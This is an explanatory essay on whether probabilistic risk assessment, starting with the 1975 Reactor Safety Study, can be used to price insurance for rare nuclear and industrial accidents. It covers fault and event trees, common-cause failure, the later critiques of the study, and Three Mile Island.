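# Probabilistic Risk Assessment as a Basis for Pricing Nuclear and Industrial Accident Risk

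## What does an insurer need to know to price a rare accident?

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a way of calculating how often a complex system will suffer accidents of each size when too few have happened to measure this directly. Analysts list the ways a plant could fail, estimate how often its pumps, valves, power supplies and operators fail, and combine those rates into accident frequencies for the whole plant. Outside the United States, it is often called probabilistic safety assessment (PSA). Its first full-scope use was the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published on American power reactors in 1975. The risk had to be estimated because reactors of that type had run for only some 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), without melting any fuel.

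Regulators use probabilistic risk assessment mainly to find a plant's weak points. Using it to price insurance is more demanding, but it is attractive for any hazard that could do great harm and has no record of losses, including catastrophic failures of AI systems. Whether an insurer can base a price on a calculated accident frequency depends on what goes into the premium and what the premium is for.

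### Building a premium

An insurer sells a policy before it knows what the policy will cost, and it may not find out for years. *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), a textbook for trainee actuaries, therefore bases the premium on a forecast. The premium should cover the losses and expenses that the insurer expects from the policy and leave a target profit. Past losses serve only as evidence about future ones, so in principle an engineering calculation could take their place.

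Two numbers describe any one kind of accident. Its frequency is how often it happens per unit of exposure, such as a car insured for a year or a reactor-year, and its severity is what it costs when it does happen. Their product is the expected loss, the average yearly cost of carrying that risk over a very long run. Where accidents differ in size, the insurer does the multiplication for each and adds up the results. A policy also has a limit, the most that the insurer will pay, so an accident that costs more than the limit enters the sum at the limit:

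expected loss = the sum, over all possible accidents, of frequency × (the damage or the policy limit, whichever is smaller)

On top of this comes the loading, which pays for expenses, capital, profit and uncertainty. *Premium Foundations*, a chapter of an open actuarial textbook, gives the usual arithmetic. If V is the share of the premium that goes on costs such as sales commissions, and Q the share kept for profit and contingencies, then

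premium = (expected loss + fixed expenses) ÷ (1 − V − Q)

The formula works well for motor insurance. In the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Collision coverage* (2025), a digest of American claims for crash damage to the policyholder's own vehicle, recent models averaged 5.9 claims per 100 vehicle-years and $10,267 per claim. The expected loss is therefore about $604 a year for each vehicle. If V is 20% and Q is 5%, as in one of the textbook's exercises, the premium is $805 before fixed expenses.

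An insurer can check the $604 against its own claims within a year. With 100,000 such cars, it should see about 5,900 claims in that time. If crashes are independent of one another, chance will rarely move that count up or down by more than about 150 (under 3%), so an error of a tenth in the estimated frequency would show. The institute's database is larger still, drawing on companies with more than 85% of the US private car market, according to Huang in *Auto insurance*.

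### A loss expected once in 10,000 years

Suppose a plant is expected to have one disastrous accident in 10,000 years of operation, with damage far above a policy limit of $500 million. The expected insured loss is $500 million divided by 10,000, or $50,000 a year, and the same loading as for the car brings the premium to about $67,000. Now suppose the insurer covers 100 such plants for 40 years, or 4,000 plant-years, and sees no accident. The table gives the chance of that record for three possible true accident frequencies, assuming accidents occur independently.

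| True frequency per plant-year | Expected loss per plant per year | Chance of no accident in 4,000 plant-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $500,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $50,000 | 67% |
| 1 in 100,000 | $5,000 | 96% |

Forty years without an accident are good evidence against the first row, but they do very little to distinguish the second from the third, although the fair premium differs tenfold between them. One accident would not show which row is right either, since a plant population with a true frequency of 1 in 10,000 per plant per year has a one-in-three chance of producing at least one in that time. To know the frequency to within about 20%, the insurer would need about 100 accidents. At that frequency, 100 plants would take 10,000 years to produce them, far longer than any of the plants would operate.

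Reinsurers, who insure other insurers against their largest losses, divide a contract's annual premium by its policy limit to get the rate on line. *Basics of Reinsurance Pricing* (Clark, 1996) gives the example of a $2.5 million premium for a $10 million limit, a rate on line of 25%. The inverse of this rate is the payback period, the number of years of premium needed to pay for one total loss, which is four years in this example. The average premium for an American site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025 (NRC, *Nuclear Insurance*), and the limit is $500 million per site (American Nuclear Insurers, *Insurance*). The rate on line is therefore about 0.2%, and the payback period about 450 years. Because the premium also has to pay for smaller claims, expenses and capital, the payback period is not the insurers' estimate of how often a reactor will exhaust its policy.

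Rarity also increases the loading for risk. The actuarial paper *Risk Loads for Insurers* compares two policies with the same expected loss of $1,000. One carries a 1% chance of losing $100,000 and the other, in effect, a 0.1% chance of losing $1 million. Under a rule that adds 0.5% of the standard deviation of the losses (a measure of how widely they vary around their average), the first costs $1,050 before expenses and the second $1,158. The same rule would add $25,000 to the $50,000 expected loss for the plant above. The loading is therefore 5% of the expected loss for the first policy, 16% for the second and 50% for the plant, and the insurer has to calculate it from an accident frequency that it cannot check.

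### The curve that a risk assessment produces

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, describe the result of a PRA as a list of triplets, each consisting of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. The scenarios come from event trees and fault trees, diagrams that trace how one failure leads to another. Sorting the scenarios by damage and adding up their likelihoods, starting with the worst, produces a curve that gives the frequency of accidents at least as bad as any chosen amount of damage. Kaplan and Garrick insist that the risk is the whole curve rather than its average, because a rare disaster and frequent minor accidents can have the same average. The best-known curves are those of the Reactor Safety Study. It put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, most likely with less than $1 million of damage to property outside the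 plant. Its estimates were 1 in 100,000 for damage of $150 million, 1 in a million for $1 billion, and 1 in a billion for the worst case, $14 billion.

An insurer needs both the size of a possible loss and its probability to set a premium, and a PRA curve gives both. An official study in 1957 had already estimated that a reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and destroy $7 billion of property, but the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that the study's sponsors could offer only a poll of experts on the probability, and admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would. Reinsurers once priced a 1-in-20-year catastrophe by charging 5% of the loss each year. Now, as Clark explains, they mostly rely on computer models that simulate hurricanes or earthquakes, estimate the damage to each insured building, and produce an average annual loss and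 a curve of the chance of exceeding each amount. A PRA curve has the same shape, so it seems that insurers could use it to set prices in the same way.

The same method can be applied to the four points from 1975. If each point is read as the chance of at least that much damage, and the points are joined by straight lines on logarithmic scales, the expected property damage is roughly $5,000 per reactor-year in the dollars of the time. A policy with a limit of $150 million would cover a little over $2,000 of that. These figures illustrate the method but are no guide to a fair premium, because a review group faulted the study's summary and its calculations. The commission accepted the group's findings in 1979, as the NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issues Policy Statement on Reactor Safety Study* (1979) records. The figures do show how much a limit matters, since more than half of the expected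 damage on this curve lies above the $150 million at which the insurer stops paying.

### Three uses of a price

How accurate the curve must be, and which part of it matters, depends on what the price is for. An insurer's first concern is to stay solvent, which depends on more than the expected loss. Radetzki and Radetzki, in *Private Arrangements to Cover Large-scale Liabilities* (2000), imagine a 0.3% yearly chance of a $20 billion catastrophe somewhere among the 350 reactors of the industrialised countries. The expected loss is $60 million a year, but the insurers would need $20 billion available from the start because the catastrophe could come next year. The policy limit protects an insurer from ruin, and the insurer knows that limit exactly because it wrote the contract. If the limit is small relative to its capital, the insurer can survive even if its frequency estimate is badly wrong.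 It can also charge extra to be safe, as far as customers and regulators allow. Damage above the limit does not add to what it pays.

Victims, by contrast, need the money to exist after the accident, whatever anyone charged for the risk beforehand, so what matters most to them is how large the damage could get and whether the fund would cover it. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear liability, partly to ensure such a fund. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Price-Anderson Act* that the law capped the industry's liability and set up a way to have compensation available up to that cap. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the total at up to $15.5 billion per accident, of which only $500 million is ordinary insurance. The other $15 billion would come from the owners of the 95 covered reactors, who would pay up to $158 million per reactor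 after an accident. This second layer can operate without a forecast of how often accidents happen, but a poor forecast of their size could leave victims without full compensation.

The third use is to make a plant's operator pay for the risk it imposes on other people, so that it considers that risk when deciding what to build and how carefully to run it. The charge has to cover all of the expected damage, without a cap. If the accident that happens once in 10,000 years costs $20 billion, the expected damage is $2 million a year, while the expected loss under a $500 million policy is still $50,000. Even an exactly correct premium for that policy would leave 97.5% of the expected damage out of the operator's accounts. Radetzki and Radetzki call the uncovered top layer, which in practice falls to governments, a subsidy to the industry. Errors in either direction do harm, since a charge set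 far too low leaves most of the subsidy in place and one set far too high can close plants that are worth more than the harm they risk. This use therefore requires the most accuracy from a PRA, at the end of the curve where there is the least evidence.

### Relative and absolute numbers

One test of any calculated risk is whether it gives the size of the expected loss or only a comparison with other risks. Car insurers publish both. The Highway Loss Data Institute gives each class of vehicle a loss index on which the average is 100. Midsize station wagons score 63 and very large luxury cars 278. These scores show which class costs more to insure and by what multiple, but an insurer can't calculate a premium from them without knowing that 100 stands for $604.

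Relative estimates are enough to rank risks, but an insurer setting a price needs the absolute estimate to be about right. If a PRA makes every accident at a plant look ten times rarer than it is, an engineer can still use it to decide which weak point to repair first, but the premium will be a tenth of what it should be. Even a ranking fails if the errors differ from one item to the next, as when the analyst has overlooked a hazard at one plant but not at another. Radetzki and Radetzki point out that plant owners in a mutual pool, who agree to share one another's losses after the event, also need to know only how their risks compare, whereas an insurer has to price each one.

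How accurate an estimate must be depends on its use. In the motor example, the loading is a quarter of the premium, so the premium still covers losses a third higher than forecast. The Reactor Safety Study gave its probabilities a margin of error of a factor of five in either direction, which would turn the $5,000 worked out above into a range of $1,000 to $26,000. When the NRC reassessed five plants in 1990, it advised caution with any calculated core damage frequency below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year because of the remaining uncertainties in the method. An insurer with a low limit and ample capital may tolerate errors of that size, as long as it has not charged too little. According to Radetzki and Radetzki, underwriters of the first jetliners charged eight times what later proved sufficient, and airlines bought the cover. But an error of a factor of eight in either direction is too large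 for a charge meant to match the harm a plant may do.

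## How did the Reactor Safety Study calculate accident probabilities?

Brookhaven National Laboratory produced the official accident estimate of 1957, a report numbered WASH-740. Congress was drafting the Price-Anderson Act, and the report gave it the upper limit it wanted on what a reactor accident could cost. The Brookhaven scientists had no usable probability for such an accident because, as Bartel explains in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (2016), nobody had a method for calculating one. General Electric had tried in 1953 for the government's plutonium reactors at Hanford. It planned to calculate the chance of a disaster from the chain of small failures that would lead to it. Eight months later, the company concluded that it could not get realistic figures, because its statisticians did not know reactors and its engineers did not know statistics.

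Brookhaven began an update in 1964, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, obtained two estimates of the probability of a major accident. The first, based on limited operating data, was no more than one accident in 500 reactor-years. The second relied partly on judgment and ranged from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion. According to the American Nuclear Society's history, regulators thought the estimates were useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

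By 1972, Congress had to decide whether to extend the Price-Anderson Act's limit on nuclear liability. The AEC's chairman told the responsible committee that August that a new study would provide a basis for recommendations, according to a policy statement that the NRC lawyer Lewis (1979) circulated. The AEC also had a public relations motive, since its general manager hoped the new report would bury WASH-740. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study. It took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million.

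### Breaking a rare accident into common failures

Rasmussen's team started from the idea that people can calculate the chance of an event they have never seen if it is a combination of events they have seen often. In the final report, published by the NRC, the example is poker: four of a kind turns up about once in 4,000 hands, so the chance of getting it twice in a row is about 1 in 16 million. Multiplying the probabilities this way is correct only if the events are independent, which is true of hands dealt from a shuffled deck but often not of machine failures in the same building.

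The team first listed the initiating events, the disturbances that could start an accident. To find them, it worked back from a release of radioactivity. By far the largest part of a plant's radioactivity is in the reactor core, and a large amount can escape only if fuel melts. That happens only if the fuel produces heat faster than the plant removes it. Fuel can melt even after the reactor shuts down, because its radioactive material still gives off heat, at first about 7% of the previous power. Two kinds of event can make the fuel overheat. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe or vessel breaks and the cooling water escapes. The team considered pipe breaks from half an inch to about three feet across, as well as ruptures of the reactor vessel and other large components. A transient is any other disturbance that calls for a shutdown, such as the loss of outside electricity. Each plant had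 about ten transients a year, including a few planned shutdowns.

This reasoning was also the team's main argument that it had not forgotten anything important, though the team admitted that nobody could prove the list complete. Omissions are a serious problem because, as Wood points out in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* (1981), any accident left out makes the total too low. The team left out sabotage because it found no convincing way to estimate the probability.

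The study's 1974 draft also set earthquakes aside. It put the yearly chance of an earthquake stronger than the plant's design standard at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and the chance that an earthquake at the standard would lead to a core melt at between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. Multiplying the higher figures gives 1 in 100,000 a year, a fifth of the study's final estimate for core melts from all causes. The regulatory staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (1974) reviewed the draft and thought its treatment of earthquakes was too shallow to justify setting them aside.

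For the more complex initiating events, the team then drew event trees. An event tree branches at each safety system that could change the outcome, with one branch for success and one for failure. In the report's simplified example, a large pipe breaks and four systems matter: electric power, emergency core cooling, the equipment that removes radioactivity from the air inside the containment building, and the containment itself. Four systems with two outcomes each give 16 possible sequences. Nothing else works without electricity, so the branches after a power failure can be deleted, which removes about half of the tree. The frequency of each remaining sequence is the frequency of the pipe break multiplied by the probability of each success or failure in the sequence. Each probability has to be calculated given what has already failed.

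The trees did not represent partial failure. If too little of a system's equipment worked, the team treated the whole system as failed, and it treated any melting as a complete core melt. These simplifications raise the estimate. Although the AEC's regulatory staff worried that the draft left out earthquakes, they believed its core melt frequency was substantially too high.

Emergency systems had failed too rarely for anyone to read their failure probabilities from records. The team therefore calculated most of them with fault trees, a technique that Bell Labs had devised in 1962 for the American missile programme. The analyst starts from the failure of the system and works back through its possible causes to parts with recorded failure rates. Two kinds of junction connect the levels:

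- At an OR gate, any one of the causes is enough. The analyst adds their probabilities, which is accurate enough when they are small.
- At an AND gate, all the causes must occur together, and the analyst multiplies.

In the report's example, the safety systems lose power if either the alternating current that drives them or the direct current that controls them fails. An OR gate joins these two failures, so if each has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the chance of losing power is 1 in 500. The alternating current fails only if both the outside grid and the plant's diesel generators fail, so an AND gate joins those two.

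Reactors had not yet run long enough to give failure rates for most of their parts, so the team borrowed rates from coal- and oil-fired power stations, chemical plants and other industry. Specialists raised the rates for parts that would have to work in radiation or hot steam. For most of the resulting rates, the top of the uncertainty range was 10 or 100 times the bottom, and for a few it was 1,000 times. The team described each range with a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from all the distributions to find the range for the whole system.

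The fault trees also included human errors, with their own rates. For example, a working pump will fail when needed if someone closed its valve for a test and forgot to reopen it. In many cases, such errors and downtime for testing or maintenance contributed more to a system's failure probability than hardware failures did.

The team was not very concerned about the rough data. It argued that an engineer comparing two designs may need errors below a factor of three, but that a study of very improbable accidents can often tolerate a factor of 10 or more. That tolerance is reasonable for comparing reactors with hazards thousands of times more likely, but not for setting an insurance premium. Where plants had records of how often whole systems failed, the team could check its calculated probabilities, and they closely matched the records. This supports the fault trees, but no such records existed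 for complete accidents.

### Two pumps with a shared cause

An example with invented numbers shows how the calculation works and where it can go wrong. An emergency cooling system has two identical pumps, either of which can cool the core alone. When a pump is needed, there is a 4 in 1,000 chance that it will not start, a 3 in 1,000 chance that its valve will stick, and a 3 in 1,000 chance that a technician has left it shut off after maintenance. An OR gate adds these to get 10 in 1,000, or 1 in 100. The system fails only if both pumps fail, so an AND gate multiplies 1 in 100 by 1 in 100. If the pumps fail independently, cooling fails once in 10,000 demands.

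Now suppose that the same technician services both pumps on the same day, and that one in six of the maintenance errors leaves both of them shut off. This is a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent parts fail from one shared cause. Its probability is 0.003 ÷ 6, or 0.0005, which is 5% of each pump's failures. The other 95% remain independent, so the fault tree now has two routes to the loss of both pumps:

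chance that both pumps fail = 0.0005 + (0.0095 × 0.0095) = 0.00059

Cooling now fails once in about 1,700 demands, nearly six times as often as before, and the shared cause accounts for 85% of the failures. Each pump is as reliable as it was, so an analyst looking at the failure records of single pumps would see no difference. Adding a third pump would cut the failure probability a hundredfold if the pumps were independent, but if the same technician serviced that one too, the probability would only fall from 0.00059 to 0.00050.

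| Share of each pump's failures that disable both | Chance that both fail | Multiple of the independent case |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 2 |
| 5% | 1 in 1,700 | 6 |
| 10% | 1 in 900 | 11 |

If more than a few percent of pump failures have a shared cause, the calculated probability that both pumps fail depends almost entirely on that fraction. It is also the hardest input to measure, because two pumps fail together far less often than one fails alone.

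An event tree turns this into a frequency per reactor-year. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 100 reactor-years and the plant then needs its pumps. Electric power has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing at the same time, which would stop both pumps. If cooling fails for either reason, the core melts. Suppose also that the containment breaks open early in a tenth of core melts when there is power to cool the building, and in all of them when there is none.

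| Events per million reactor-years | Independent pumps | 5% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Power works but both pumps fail | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Power fails, so neither pump can run | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All core melts | 2.0 | 6.9 |
| Core melts with early containment failure | 1.1 | 1.6 |

The shared cause raises the core melt frequency from 1 in 500,000 to about 1 in 145,000 per reactor-year. Early containment failures, which would cause most of the damage outside the plant, increase by less than half because most of them follow a loss of power. An error in one branch can therefore change the frequency of small accidents much more than that of large ones, or the reverse. The power failure is also a shared cause, but the event tree shows it. If the analyst had multiplied the chance of losing power by the chance of losing both pumps, as if they were unrelated, the estimate for that sequence would have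 been 1 in 10 billion instead of 1 in a million.

### How the study treated common-cause failure

Published estimates had disagreed by far more than this. In a late-1960s dispute over whether a reactor might fail to shut down when it should, General Electric put the probability at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called the figure "nonsense". Other experts' estimates ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, according to the American Nuclear Society's history. E. P. Epler, the consultant who had raised the issue, estimated 1 in 1,000 after allowing for shared causes of failure, such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect. A manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

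Rasmussen's team considered these failures the most uncertain part of its work. It called them common mode failures; the term "common cause" appears in the title of a later guide for analysts, *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (Mosleh, Fleming and colleagues, 1988). The team looked for them at every stage of the calculation:

- In the event trees, where the failure of one system disabled another, it gave the second failure a probability of one.
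- It drew the fault trees in enough detail to show any hardware that several systems shared.
- When it put numbers into the fault trees, it checked whether one operator could make several of the errors, whether technicians tested several parts together, and whether the conditions of an accident could disable several parts at once.
- It repeated these checks across all the systems in an accident sequence.
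- Engineers then re-examined the sequences that contributed most to the result, looking for connections that the earlier steps had missed.

Some shared causes might still have escaped notice, so the team also calculated the largest effect they could have. The term for this in the relevant appendix's title, as listed by the NRC, is "bounding techniques". In the example above, the chance of losing both pumps cannot exceed the chance of losing one, which is 1 in 100. If shared causes can only make a double failure more likely, the chance is also at least 1 in 10,000. Where the upper bound would have significantly changed the probability of an accident, the team checked the equipment again for a shared cause.

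The AEC's regulatory staff praised this effort but found a gap in how the draft treated related failures. It relied on what they called failure-rate coupling, which gave similar parts the same uncertain failure rate but still assumed that each part failed independently. For the two pumps, the failure rate might be 1 in 100 or 1 in 50, but this method would square it in either case. The staff wanted the team to add design and manufacturing errors that would cause related parts to fail. According to the policy statement that Lewis circulated, a review group later found the study's error margins much too narrow, partly because common-cause failures were difficult to quantify.

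### From a melted core to deaths and damage

The team found that the consequences of a core melt depended mainly on how and when the containment failed. Engineers had commonly assumed that any core melt would be a public disaster. In a plant with a large containment building, the molten fuel would most probably melt through the floor after half a day to a day, and the soil would trap most of the radioactivity. In a smaller building, gases from the melting core and the decomposing concrete would probably burst the structure some hours after the melt. In rare cases, a steam explosion inside the reactor vessel could drive a large piece of metal through the containment and release much more radioactivity.

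For each type of sequence, a computer program calculated how much of each of 54 radioactive isotopes would escape. The team then grouped similar sequences into release categories, each with its own mix of isotopes, timing and point of release, and added up the frequencies within each category. A few sequences usually accounted for most of a category's total. Because the size of each release was uncertain, the draft also moved some probability between neighbouring categories. The AEC's regulatory staff noted that some categories got more of their probability from their neighbours than from their own sequences, and asked for a fuller justification.

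In the last step, the team modeled the consequences of each release. They took 90 samples of weather from a year of hourly records at six typical sites and calculated how the wind would carry and disperse the radioactivity. They used census data to count the people living in each of 16 directions around the reactor sites, and records of real evacuations to estimate how quickly those downwind might leave. The model then converted radiation doses into deaths, assuming that a whole-body dose of 320 rads had a 0.01% chance of killing someone within a year, a dose of 510 rads had a 50% chance, and a dose of 750 rads was nearly certain to.

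The team multiplied the probabilities of the release, the weather and the exposed population to get the probability of each outcome, and did this for 140,000 combinations. This multiplication also assumes that the three are independent. A violent storm might cause an accident, but the team reasoned that it would also dilute the radioactivity quickly, so the two effects would roughly cancel out.

The study's property damage figure covered the cost of moving and housing people, cleaning up, and losing the use of land, buildings and crops. It left out damage to the plant and the cost of replacing its electricity. It also left out deaths and illness, as Wood notes, although people would claim for those too. The expected damage of roughly $5,000 per reactor-year, calculated earlier from the study's property curve, is therefore less than the full liability, even if every probability behind it is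 correct.

All these results came from a detailed analysis of just two plants, Surry 1 in Virginia and Peach Bottom 2 in Pennsylvania. The team applied them to the 100 reactors it expected to be running by about 1980. It argued that this would overstate the risk, because later plants had to meet stricter safety requirements. The AEC's regulatory staff replied that the draft did not contain enough information to show how typical the two plants were.

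### The results

The Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, a forerunner of the core damage frequency used in later assessments. For 100 reactors, that is a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year. The NRC's summary gives no separate bounds for the per-reactor estimate. If the factor of five it gives for its accident curves also applies here, the range is 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year.

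Even the central estimate surprised the AEC, which had commissioned the study and had long thought of a meltdown as a one-in-a-million event. In May 1973, before he had done much fault-tree work, Rasmussen gave the same figure for a core melt with serious effects on health. The draft of August 1974 put the core melt frequency at 1 in 17,000, about 60 times higher. Small pipe breaks, human error and common-cause failures contributed most of the risk, while the ruptures of large pipes and reactor vessels that had dominated the safety debate contributed less.

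The central figures are medians, so under the team's distributions, the true value is equally likely to be higher or lower. The average of a log-normal distribution is higher than its median because a few very high values raise it. The AEC's regulatory staff estimated that using medians made the draft's accident probabilities too low by about a factor of two. This matters for pricing because an expected loss is an average.

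The study estimated the chance of an accident with at least 10 early deaths (those within about a year) at 1 in 3 million per reactor-year. The chance was 1 in 10 million for at least 100 early deaths and 1 in 100 million for at least 1,000. The worst case, with a chance of about 1 in a billion, was 3,300 early deaths and, in Wood's summary, 45,000 early illnesses. Brookhaven had estimated almost the same number of deaths in 1957, but without calculating a probability.

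The team thought that the actual number of deaths could be anywhere from a quarter to four times the calculated number, and property damage from a fifth to twice the calculated amount. It estimated that an accident forcing people to leave 20 square miles had a 1 in 100,000 chance per reactor-year, and that the largest area people would have to leave was 290 square miles.

The Executive Summary, the part most people read, compared these figures with more familiar dangers. The table shows some of these comparisons, with figures for all 100 reactors combined.

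| Event in the United States | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Air crash | once in 2 years | once in 2,000 years |
| Explosion | once in 16 years | once in 120 years |
| Hurricane | once in 5 years | once in 25 years |
| Earthquake | once in 20 years | once in 50 years |
| Meteorite impact | once in 100,000 years | once in a million years |
| Accident at one of 100 reactors | once in 100,000 years | once in a million years |

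On these figures, 100 reactors were as likely as meteorites to kill 1,000 Americans at once. The summary also put the yearly chance of a reactor accident killing a person who lived near a plant at 1 in 5 billion. The idea of comparing reactors with other risks came from James Ramey, an AEC commissioner who saw its value for public relations. But the comparison mixes numbers of very different quality. The frequency of air crashes with 100 or more deaths came from experience, whereas the figures for reactors and meteorites came from calculations that nobody could check against events.

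The table also counts only early deaths. For accidents with a chance of 1 in a million per reactor-year, the study estimated 170 additional cancers a year, declining over a few decades. The total could reach several thousand. At the same probability, its curve for early deaths shows fewer than ten deaths. A charge for imposed risk that counted only early deaths would therefore miss most of the health harm the study predicted.

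## What did its critics find, and how did later assessments differ?

Criticism in Congress began with the Executive Summary, which compared the risk from reactors with that from meteorites. Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the NRC, thought the agency drew more reassurance from the study than its contents could support. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a January 1979 television discussion on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, he said he was also troubled that people had used the study to help pass the Price-Anderson Act's limit on liability. After letters from Udall, the NRC set up a review group in July 1977, chaired by Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The seven members delivered their findings in September 1978 in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978).

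### The Lewis group's findings

The group could not determine whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low. But it believed the margins of error were generally "greatly understated", according to the policy statement that the NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress. Many failure rates rested on too little data, nobody could quantify common-cause failures properly, and some statistical procedures were questionable. Harold Lewis said on television that Rasmussen's team had looked for more precision than its data and tools allowed, and that he thought Rasmussen agreed.

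With a log-normal distribution, wider margins around the same median raise the average, and with it the expected loss. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide by NRC staff, gives an example in which the median core damage frequency is 1 in 100,000 and the true value has a 90% chance of lying within a factor of 10 either way. The average is then 2.7 times the median. By the same arithmetic, the Reactor Safety Study's factor of five makes the average 1.6 times the median, and a factor of 20 would make it 5.3 times. So if the study's medians were right and its margins too narrow, the expected loss was too low, possibly by a factor of three or more.

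The group called the Executive Summary a poor description of the report because it left out the full extent of an accident's possible consequences and gave too little emphasis to the uncertainty. Readers could therefore think reactors were safer than the study justified. Harold Lewis told the commission that the summary was a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks, and that it did not belong in the report.

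Peer review had also gone badly. The NRC had announced in 1975 that the team had carefully considered more than 1,800 pages of comments, but the group found that the team had failed to acknowledge some convincing criticisms and had evaded others. The report was so unclear that reviewers struggled to follow its reasoning. This was a serious fault because nobody could test the study's main results against accidents, which left outside review as one of the few checks available.

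Even so, the group considered the study a substantial advance and the most complete single picture of reactor accident probabilities at the time. It thought fault trees and event trees, with adequate data, were the best tool for estimating those probabilities. It also credited the team with mapping many accident sequences and showing that harms besides early deaths were worth counting. It recommended that the NRC use the method much more widely, especially to direct research and regulation to the weakest points.

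### What the NRC withdrew and what it kept

The NRC accepted these findings on 18 January 1979. It withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the Executive Summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. It also accepted that nobody should use the study's absolute risk values uncritically in regulation or public policy, and it did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk of a reactor accident as reliable.

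The commission did not reject the rest. It expected its staff to keep using parts of the study where the data and techniques were good enough, and it supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment in regulation. Its instructions to staff separated relative from absolute numbers:

- Staff could use the study's probabilities to compare designs or requirements if they took the group's criticisms into account, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision.
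- They could rank accident sequences by importance. They could estimate the absolute failure probability of a system only with adequate data, and only if they could quantify the uncertainty or defend a cautious analysis.
- When they compared reactors with other risks, they had to show the wide uncertainty and note how hard it is to be confident in estimates far below anything that experience has tested.

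Hendrie told Physics Today that the method was very useful for comparing risks, even where the data were too poor to give a decent final probability.

Some later accounts make the NRC's response sound harsher than the 1979 instructions show it was. Herbert Kouts, a member of the Lewis group, later chaired a committee on the NRC's next large risk study. In *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*, the NRC official Taylor (1990) passed on that committee's view that the NRC had in effect rejected the 1975 study and told its staff to avoid the method.

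The NRC had relied on the study less than the publicity suggested. In December 1978, its staff surveyed their own use of it, and the NRC lawyer Lewis circulated the results with the policy statement. Many documents mentioned the study, but it had played a substantive part in only a few licensing matters, and the staff thought three of these needed another look. In one, they had used the study's overall core melt probability as a benchmark for how rarely a reactor should fail to shut down.

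### Were the numbers too low or too high?

Henry Kendall, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had helped found the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the nuclear industry's safety claims. The group assembled 13 people to examine the study and published a critique of about 200 pages, *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977). On television in 1979, Kendall called the study's central numerical conclusions technically bankrupt. He argued that the uncertainties were too great to rule out that reactors were unsafe, though he conceded that this was unproven and might be false. He wanted the NRC to review every operating reactor and shut some of them down. Harold Lewis did not think his own group's report justified a review of every reactor.

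EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, found much the same faults as the Lewis group but reached the opposite conclusion. The two disagreed only on the treatment of failures to shut down and on whether the study's numbers leaned towards optimism or pessimism. EPRI argued that the results could be too low by a factor of four at most. It thought the average was most likely too high by a factor of 12, and it agreed with the critics that the error bars were too small, most likely by a factor of 13.

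If EPRI's factors applied equally to every accident, the expected property damage of about $5,000 per reactor-year worked out earlier would most likely fall to about $400, but could be as high as $20,000. Kendall would not have accepted even that upper limit. Both sides agreed that the estimate was very uncertain but disagreed about what to assume in the meantime, which an insurer must also decide when it sets a loading.

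### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks after the policy statement, on 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the feedwater that carried away its heat. The reactor shut down, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. Because of misleading instrument readings, the operators believed the system held too much water and cut back the emergency pumps that were refilling it. This uncovered the top of the core, and Siu and colleagues cite an estimate that fuel began to melt about 40 minutes later. Very little radioactivity escaped. By Siu and colleagues' figures, the Chernobyl accident of 1986 released about two million times as much iodine-131.

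Rasmussen's team had pointed to much of what went wrong at Three Mile Island when it ranked small losses of coolant, routine disturbances and human error above the rupture of a large pipe. The Kemeny Commission, which investigated the accident for the president, noted that it was of the type the study had rated most probable for a similar reactor. *Failing the Grade* (Lochbaum, 2000) quotes Robert Bernero of the NRC as saying in 1983 that the nuclear community had concentrated on comparing calculated risks with safety goals and neglected the uses of risk analysis that had anticipated such an accident.

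The study was a poorer guide to other parts of the accident. The operators had cut back a safety system that was working. Analysts call a harmful action like this an error of commission, and the Kouts committee found in 1990 that assessments still commonly left such errors out. The study had also assumed that every core melt would breach the containment, but the containment at Three Mile Island held. Within a year, several people had noticed that far less radioactive material had escaped than the study suggested. The team had assumed that iodine would escape as a vapour that does not dissolve in water. Later research indicated that it combines with caesium to form a soluble salt, so water in the plant retains much of it. Leaving out errors of commission makes accidents look too rare, while the assumptions about containment and iodine make them look too damaging. These errors partly offset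 each other in an expected loss, but nobody could know by how much.

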